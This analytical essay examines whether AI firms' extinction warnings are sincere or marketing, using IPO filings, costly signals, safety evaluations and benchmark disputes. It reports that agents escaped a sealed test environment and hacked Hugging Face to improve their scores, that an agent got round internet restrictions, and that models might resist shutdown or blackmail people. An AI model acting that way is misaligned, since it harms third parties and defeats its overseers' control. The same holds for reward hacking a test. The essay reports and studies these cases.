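The accusation about regulation is the most serious. Economists call it regulatory capture when established firms shape rules to burden their competitors. Ng argues that a company may spend billions of dollars training a model, only for a research group or a rival to release a comparable one for free. If regulators come to see free models as dangerous, that competitor disappears. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, made the same accusation more bluntly on CNBC. He said that AI companies know they have no "moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep rivals out, and are trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

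The rules a company asks for can be evidence of whether it believes its own warnings. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is high enough to leave most small companies alone. It could still block a powerful model that its makers want to publish for anyone to download, because nobody can recall such a model afterwards, and Ng wants to protect competition from these models. Zeteo has the opposite objection, that the bill seems to tolerate anything up to 50 casualties. Both objections could be fair, but it would be odd for Anthropic to want a rule that also binds its own best models if it thought the danger was imaginary.

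Jensen Huang of Nvidia has become harsher about the warnings. In May he said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful, according to Ma (2026). In July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged Washington not to let "science fiction" drive policy, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported. He also suggested that some companies might benefit from rules written in their favour, without naming any. In October, at a conference in Berlin, he called the warnings "cheap" and "made up".

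Nvidia has an obvious interest in the AI labs expanding faster, because it sells more chips when they do. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, and he tells customers that AI is immensely powerful without mentioning extinction. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also promises superintelligence, and he says that competition and legal liability give the labs reason enough to be careful. Their approach suggests that frightening people is not the best way to sell AI. Anthropic and OpenAI may gain more from warnings, because they are younger than Nvidia and Meta and depend more on outside funding.

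### Sincere warnings that still sell

Several critics think the warnings work as advertising even when the people who give them are honest. Serazio writes that the doomsday talk is part of the sell, "intentional or not". In Jacobin, Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's term to Coxon and Hubinger but does not doubt that they believe what they say. He argues that insiders who think there is a 10% chance of extinction go on building AI because they expect less careful people to build it otherwise, so the danger becomes their reason for continuing and for needing more money. Seymour notes that such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

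This is a good account of how a warning can serve a company, and the history supports it. Seymour's argument is weaker on whether the danger exists. He says that an LLM has no more internal goals than a thermostat, that a researcher who talks of its "goals" is only describing regular behaviour, and that the fear of a hostile superintelligence depends on confusing such behaviour with internal goals. But regular behaviour is enough to do harm. A chess program will take your queen without any desire to win. If a system reliably acts as though it is trying to avoid being switched off, the engineer who wants to switch it off has a problem, whether or not the system has an inner life. Seymour would have had a stronger argument if he had said that nobody has shown such behaviour to be stable outside tests, or dangerous at scale.

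The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and objects that interviewers assume the people who make the technology know best. Emily Bender complained that month about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", saying that insiders were met with wide-eyed belief while critics were "relegated to the 'sceptics box'". Her objection is partly right. Coxon's experience of training a language model is a good guide to what the next one may be able to do, but a much poorer guide to how governments, armies and hospitals would respond to it. That experience is still relevant, and few of the critics have had access to the labs' unreleased models.

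*AGI Hype*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how the warnings could benefit the industry even if they led to new laws. It considers whether lawmakers write rules for AGI or for today's AI, and whether AGI then arrives.

| | AGI arrives | AGI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules aim at AGI | The rules may help, and the effect on companies is unclear | Companies profit from today's AI under few restrictions |
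| Rules aim at today's AI | The rules do not fit, and the effect on companies is unclear | The rules limit what companies can do |

The only column with a clear outcome for the industry shows it doing better if lawmakers worry about AGI. The essay concedes that incentives can't prove intentions, and one commenter added that Altman's interest in the hype does not make AGI less likely. The table also treats rules as aimed at one or the other, but a requirement to test AI agents before release or to report break-ins would apply to both.

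The technology critic Paris Marx wrote *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* for Zeteo. The headline accuses the industry of lining its pockets, but his opening argument is milder. He says the warnings resemble the plot of a science-fiction film and that readers should treat the industry's account with caution. The advice is reasonable, but later events can resemble a film, and readers still have to decide what to believe.

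In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport takes the insiders at their word and is more alarmed by them than the sceptics are. If Hubinger means what he says, his employer is knowingly running a risk of killing billions of people who have not agreed to it, so the suspicion that he is only advertising is, in a way, the kinder interpretation.

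### The test case of Claude Mythos Preview

Most of this dispute concerns machines that do not exist yet, but in April 2026 Anthropic warned about one that did. It announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said the model would not go on general sale, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do great damage with it. Instead, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first.

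Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast later that month. He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then selling them a bomb shelter for $100 million.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already tried Mythos for itself. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

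Three successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had nobody defending it, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would get into a well-protected one. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the model had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed.

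These results rebut one form of Altman's charge, that Anthropic was bluffing about an ordinary model. If it had been, the institute should have found the model about as good as the older ones. The results do much less to explain why Anthropic held the model back.

| Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos | What outside testers should find |
|---|---|
| A bluff about an ordinary model | Little or no improvement on older models |
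| Fear of what criminals would do | A clear improvement |
| Publicity for a strong model | A clear improvement |
| Too little computing power to serve everyone | A clear improvement |

The institute found a clear improvement, but three of the four explanations predict that, so its tests can't distinguish between those three. Anthropic could also have had several of these reasons at once.

Within weeks the institute found that GPT-5.5, a new OpenAI model, was nearly as good at the same exercises, finishing the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale with filters meant to block misuse, but by then it was also restricting access to its best hacking tools, keeping a more permissive version for approved security workers. One could conclude that Anthropic's restrictions were more dramatic than necessary, or that OpenAI took a risk that Anthropic would not.

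The institute tested hacking, so its results are of almost no use in judging Hubinger's 10%. Outsiders also need the companies' cooperation to run this kind of check. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reported that Anthropic refused to submit a later model, Mythos 5.1, for testing by the institute before release. If that is true, the company gave up the best available answer to the suspicion that its warnings are advertising.

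### Warnings from people with no product

The fear of machines taking over is much older than the AI companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades (transcript at openparliament.ca). He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but thought they were mostly frightened of what they were building and wanted somebody to defuse the race.

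Mark O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) supports Krueger on the dates. Just over a decade ago, O'Connell, an Irish writer, spent months listening to people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity unless somebody built in safeguards. They had hardly any AI product to promote at the time. Their figurehead was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known example is a machine that turns all available matter, people included, into paper clips because its owner told it to make as many as possible. O'Connell has no wish to flatter the industry. He did not believe the warnings then, and he says Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement over authors' books.

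The dates show that the companies did not invent the warnings, but the companies may still have used them since, and Ng's accusation is about use. It fits some speakers much better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and in September he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Stuart Russell has compared the risk of superintelligence to nuclear war, as has Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. Nate Soares, whose essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* Zeteo paired with Marx's, thinks that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He has a book to sell, but he runs a non-profit and wants the labs to stop, which would not serve their shareholders.

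None of these people can prove that the danger is real, and Hinton may be wrong about extinction despite his expertise in neural networks. But a wish to raise Anthropic's share price can't explain his warnings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Nobody had told them to, and they seem to have done it to do better on the test. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, Hugging Face noticed an unusually sophisticated attack and reported it to the FBI. The first public account came from Hugging Face, the victim, which would be strange if the incident were advertising.

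Ng does not deny that it happened. "These are engineering problems to be solved", he said in New Delhi, and he credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously afterwards. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers made aeroplanes safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, though they never controlled the aeroplanes perfectly. He also objected to treating an AI as if it had a will of its own. Nobody blames the hammer when somebody dents a wall with it, he argued, and "my rogue AI did it" gives businesses a convenient excuse.

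He is right about responsibility, but a hammer is a poor comparison because it doesn't act on its own. A dog would be closer, since the law can hold its owner responsible for a bite even though the dog did the biting. Someone who accepts that OpenAI is to blame for the attack can still worry that its engineers didn't intend it and failed to prevent it.

Soares reads the same incident as a possible turning point, and called it "GPT's first felony". He agrees with Ng that controlling AI is ultimately an engineering problem that people can solve, but doubts they will have the time, because the labs are racing each other. Aviation became safe because investigators could study each crash and engineers could improve the next aeroplane. The same method works on AI agents that break into a company and get caught. Soares worries about a system so capable that its first serious failure would leave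 nobody able to correct it. Ng thinks technology "just doesn't work that way", but has not said how engineers would recognise that such a system was close.

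## The defence that AGI is near and its builders mean it

Ng and Soares disagree about whether engineers will have time to correct dangerous systems. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei argued that they may run out of time unless the labs slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. Others who reject the charge of hype, including Jensen Huang, go further and say AGI is already here. Amodei and Huang both had a great deal to sell at the time, so their actions matter as well as their arguments.

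### AI that helps to build AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He said this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

If a lab takes 12 months to develop a model that lets its staff work a third faster, the next model takes 9 months and the one after that 6.75. If every model brought the same speed-up, the lab could develop any number of models in under 48 months, because 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48. No real process keeps speeding up like that for long, so something has to limit it.

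Suppose instead that the staff work for only 6 of the 12 months and spend the other 6 waiting for computers to run experiments and train the model. Even infinitely fast researchers would then need 6 months for each model, so progress could at most double in speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits of this kind. Someone on Amodei's side could reply that AI may find ways to train models with less computing, which would also shorten the wait.

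Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company has changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology company. For the next two years they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied these into their work. From 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. That work is still well short of full recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds its own successor.

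Amodei's argument does not need a definition of AGI, so the complaint that the term is empty does not count against it. He argues that if machines can do AI research and keep getting better at it, their makers can use them to develop whatever abilities the machines still lack. That last step is weak, because if LeCun is right that language models are the wrong starting point, faster research on them might produce models that program very well but still cannot run a kitchen.

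Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and about as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers could check this without waiting for an attack by measuring how far such a swarm gets in a sealed copy of a large network. His prediction will have been wrong if the best agents of September 2027 cannot come close to taking over that network.

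He complained that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In his defence, he has not always wanted a slowdown. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he had only wanted attention, he could have got plenty by backing the pause. But Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and had overtaken it by September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A slowdown helps the leading company more than its rivals, so his change of mind could reflect either sincere concern or commercial interest.

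### Predictions from people with no model to sell

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. By November, Kokotajlo was saying that around 2030 was a better guess. A group that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to announce a later date.

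The group has no model to sell, but it needs donors and readers, and alarming forecasts can attract both. A larger problem is that its scenario depends on the same mechanism as Amodei's essay. If computing power turns out to limit AI research severely, both are wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions by different routes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also has no model to sell, and its median expert expects AGI much later.

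Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, is a better witness in one respect, because he changed his mind. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). People usually have some reason for abandoning a reassuring view they have defended for years. He was not a disinterested outsider, though, since he announced at the same time that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit.

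### Huang's declarations

Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, pointed out that recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure it. In late August, while presenting Nvidia's results, Huang said more cautiously that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* took his remarks as a sign that he thought the milestone unimportant. About a week later, after OpenAI released Astra, he wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

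The words "for many tasks" make the August claim much weaker, because the usual standard for AGI is most tasks. Huang is more convincing when he plays down the milestone, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. But if he thinks it hardly matters, he has no obvious reason to proclaim it, unless doing so helps to sell chips. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November for reasons unrelated to these claims, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026).

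### Acts that a marketer would avoid

Economists judge sincerity when a claim is easy to make by looking for costly signals, which are acts that would not be worthwhile for someone who was pretending. A long warranty is a common example, because a manufacturer that knows its washing machines break down would lose money on the repairs.

A company that holds back a product loses profit but gains good publicity. If it privately thinks the danger is imaginary, it will hold the product back only when the publicity is worth more than the lost profit. If it believes its own warnings, it will also count the harm it expects to avoid, and hold the product back whenever the publicity and the avoided harm together are worth more than the lost profit. Outsiders can tell the two companies apart only when the lost profit is greater than the value of the publicity but less than the value of the publicity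 plus the avoided harm. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and the company that believes its warnings fears $2 billion of harm. If the publicity is worth $300 million, only that company delays. If the publicity is worth $1.5 billion, both delay, and outsiders can't tell which one believes its warnings.

In late September OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety evaluations. OpenAI lost sales while its rivals went on selling, and news that a model has failed safety tests is bad publicity, so the decision is fair evidence that OpenAI expected the model to cause trouble. But H includes ordinary commercial harm. A carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes because it fears lawsuits, and an AI agent that ignores its instructions could bring lawsuits too. The decision is therefore only weak evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI expects extinction.

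OpenAI also paused some of its training, for two weeks in the summer and again in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Pauses slow a lab down in a race with its competitors, and it has to pay for its computers even when they are idle. But the pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity than the shelved release, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and may have wanted to reassure regulators and customers. Two weeks is also a short time, and researchers can do other work during a pause.

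OpenAI has also postponed its stock-market listing. Sam Altman said the delay was to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that the company is considering a listing next year. A company that cared only about money might also have waited, since share prices were unstable that autumn and the delay let OpenAI see what investors would pay for Anthropic.

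Anthropic's main commitment in September was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. A firm with something to hide would avoid this arrangement, since it cannot know in advance what the evaluators will find. In November, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun.

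Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting others watch is different from slowing down. Amodei's plan leaves the slowing to agreements among companies and governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so Anthropic would give up little under this part of his plan, and proposing it is weak evidence of what he believes. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, observes that two American companies dominate the frontier, and a limit on everyone would tend to keep them there. China's Global Times accused Amodei of seeking a regulatory monopoly. Amodei gives the usual defence that less careful companies would take the lead, but a company that never wanted to slow down could say the same.

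Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true of some decisions and false of others, and says the company sometimes had no real choice. Amodei says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He does this to raise standards across the industry, but the recruits' reasons also show that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire.

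Individuals have taken larger risks relative to their means. In July 2026 employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase that Amodei later adopted. Signing it was a risk, because they could not have known that the chief executive would come to agree with them. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares about ten weeks before the company sold stock to the public. His post made him famous, which may bring him other work, but fame does not explain why he would give up the money he could have made by staying if the danger were a company sales pitch.

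Kokotajlo's case is clearer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported the practice, but his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity because he expected the loss when he made it.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to Axios. People running a publicity campaign would sound more alarmed in public than in private. However, this is one man's account, and a worried researcher may attract worried colleagues. Some people inside the industry have told the BBC that they find the extinction claims vague. A vague belief can be sincere, but it is hard to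 say which actions would be inconsistent with it. An anonymous survey of staff at several labs would be better evidence than either account.

### What companies tell investors in writing

Company filings offer another check on sincerity, because American law punishes false statements in them more readily than boasts in an interview. A company is liable for a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus for a share sale, even if nobody meant to deceive. Chief executives must also personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Investors can sue over interviews and social-media posts too, but they must show that the speaker was at least reckless, and judges usually dismiss complaints about vague optimism, which lawyers call "puffery". Without an agreed definition of AGI, it would be very hard to prove that "AGI has arrived" was false. Statements about AI in annual reports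 have multiplied, which makes lawsuits over them more likely, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026).

The Motley Fool, an investment-advice company, has counted the companies that use AGI language in their US securities filings. Caporal, in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, reports that 29 did so between January 2023 and 14 October 2026, 21 of which started after June 2025. The count covers five terms, including "AGI" and "superintelligence", and only where a company is discussing its own business, such as its risks, spending or contracts. Fourteen companies described AGI as part of their strategy or an opportunity, and six as a risk.

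Of 515 large firms, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI language in them. Six other large firms have used it elsewhere, though three of them, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, only repeated a partner's words.

| Company | What its chief executive said | What it told investors in filings |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Huang, September 2026: AGI has arrived | No mention of AGI in 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023 (Caporal) |
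| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, June 2025: AGI is possible shortly after 2030 | No AGI language since 2023 (Caporal) |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2025: he is excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone | It is hard to predict when superintelligence may arrive (Caporal) |
| Anthropic | Amodei, September 2026: AI is advancing drastically faster | Its ability to measure any such acceleration is limited (Mint) |

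These differences need not mean that the executives are lying. An annual report covers matters that affect the company's results, and a firm can expect AGI without knowing how it would affect next year's sales. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which openly aims to build AGI, so a company can pursue it for years without using the word in its filings. The count also misses Amodei's preferred term, "powerful AI", and gives the same weight to a passing quotation as to a spending plan. OpenAI filed for its listing confidentially, so outsiders have no prospectus to read, and Anthropic's became public only after the count had ended.

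Anthropic published its prospectus in late October, and 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned investors that without proper safeguards advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, its prospectus gave only 38 of 277 pages to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

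These pages don't prove that Anthropic means its warnings, even though it made them under threat of lawsuits. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a danger, but hardly anyone sues one that listed too many. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common. The statement about acceleration is more informative, because a company selling shares on the promise of rapid progress would gain from sounding certain. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence on the subject comes from "lagging indicators", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'*. Amodei's essay a month earlier had no such caution about the speed-up. He may well believe what he wrote, but the prospectus suggests that Anthropic could not prove it in court.

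In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus closely and thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also says that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". If thezvi is right, Anthropic has staked its business on AI improving AI, which is good evidence that it expects this to happen but also makes its caution harder to believe.

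### What the founders stand to gain

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, with trading due to start the next day. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Two months earlier the company had hoped for $2 trillion. The warnings of September may have raised or lowered the price, but other things also changed, including the mood of the market, so the lower valuation can't show which.

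Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion, or roughly 99% of what they held. Founders who privately thought AI was about to disappoint would have wanted to sell more, though underwriters usually limit early sales. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the following 12 months, about twice its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That would be reckless if its leaders did not expect their models to improve a great deal. However, much of the money at risk belongs to investors, and people tend to take bigger risks with money that isn't theirs.

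Spending on safety is evidence against this defence. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. The figure may understate the effort, because safety work may need less computing than training new models, but it is low for a company whose head of alignment science puts the risk of extinction above 10%. Altman has shown no sign of lowering expectations. On 1 December he told a conference held by Amazon, which sells OpenAI's models, that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard (2026).

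The executives act much more like people who believe AI will soon be enormously capable than like people who believe it will probably kill everyone. Amodei's stated view is between the two. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would decide for itself when that point had come, so outsiders would have to rely on the evaluators now working in its offices to tell them whether it had kept its word.

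## What tests and economic data say about the claims

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman closed the press briefing for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When pressed, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) also quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing".

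No test can count against a spiritual concept, but Brockman did offer some reasoning. He used to expect AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it has come in bits and pieces, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). This is a sensible view of how machines improve, but if it is right, no evidence could show that the AGI era had *not* begun. Siegler noticed that Brockman and Altman both described the moment as people might see it when they look back in a few years, which nobody can check at the time.

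Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher at Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if there is no such definition, she has no more basis for saying that Astra falls short than Brockman has for saying that it qualifies.

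OpenAI was more careful in writing. Business Standard points out that the launch materials make no formal claim to AGI. They make about forty narrower numerical claims, some of which outsiders can check.

### Two scores on one benchmark

Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, drew the most attention. ARC Prize also reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the same games. The two runs used different harnesses, and the main difference was what Astra could remember.

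A model plays these games through a long series of separate requests. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, so it had to restart its reasoning from those notes at each request. With the other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed it when it grew too long.

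ARC Prize repeated both runs at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra thinking usually helped Astra a great deal when it had to rebuild its understanding from notes, but the thinking setting hardly mattered when it kept its reasoning. This suggests that most of the gap comes from memory, and that Astra can work out the games once it can remember what it has already worked out.

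Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6%, which became 99.9% on the published page. The table lists both as Provider Adapter scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI says it quotes the best score at any effort, so it probably replaced one real result with a higher one.

It is not obvious which harness is fairer. Wiping the model's reasoning between moves puts it at a disadvantage, because the people who set the human baseline kept their thoughts. But the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted in a footnote that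 Astra ran with two changed settings. With the same settings as the other models, Astra scored 62.7%, about twice the score of Opus 5, according to ARC Prize, which ran the test (Forlini gives 66%).

Scores on other tests also depend partly on the harness, the software around the model. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, the security firm Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 inside two coding tools. In one, the model produced working code 59.8% of the time and secure code 19% of the time. In the other, it produced working code 72.6% of the time and secure code 29% of the time.

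ARC Prize says that neither result shows AGI, because closed games with fixed rules cannot test every skill a person could learn. Failing them would be good evidence that a system is not AGI, but a system that passes could still fall short in other ways. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline, but the 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts.

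### The missing test of paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and in September 2025 the company published GDPval, a test of such work that covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work, such as a legal brief, spreadsheet or care plan, with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it advertised that the model matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons.

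Tech Trenches and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* both reported that GDPval was missing from the Astra launch. That is true of the launch page, whose table of professional work lists seven results, including a test of computer-aided design and one of transcribing string quartets, but not GDPval. The capability evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do not include it either, but this means little because the card is a safety document and its capability tests concern biological weapons, hacking and AI research.

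The launch page's omission of a result from the company's own test of paid work is harder to excuse. The company had just welcomed the AGI era and had every reason to publish a good result. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The two versions differ, so Astra might have done better on the official one, but the company could easily have published that result.

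Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business workflows across several applications. That is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, but still far from what a firm would need to let it work unsupervised. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, Astra scored 59.3% to Sol's 53.6%. These are clear improvements, but OpenAI's table gives no human score for either test, so the results cannot show that Astra outperforms humans.

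Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis changed its selection of tests, and Astra and Fable 5.1 then tied for first place. An index of general ability is an average, so the choice of tests has a good deal of influence on the ranking. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

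Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, objected that OpenAI had changed some of the published figures after the launch. OpenAI's figure for how often Astra made false statements about its own abilities went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back to 4.2%. Reuel and Hardy blamed "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until the score peaks. Carelessness could also explain the changes, but either explanation is a reason to wait for outside tests.

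The system card includes a test relevant to the claim that AI has begun to build AI. OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved about 32. Yet OpenAI rated the model below "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, where "High" is the level below "Critical". If OpenAI wanted to exaggerate the model's abilities, it could have given a higher rating, although that would also have required it to add safeguards.

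### How long a task the models can finish

Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the fascination with AI overtaking people "very religious". Faith may explain some of the enthusiasm, but one trend behind it can be measured. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

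| Model | Released or announced | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon grew roughly tenfold in a year. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, compared with about seven from 2019 to 2025.

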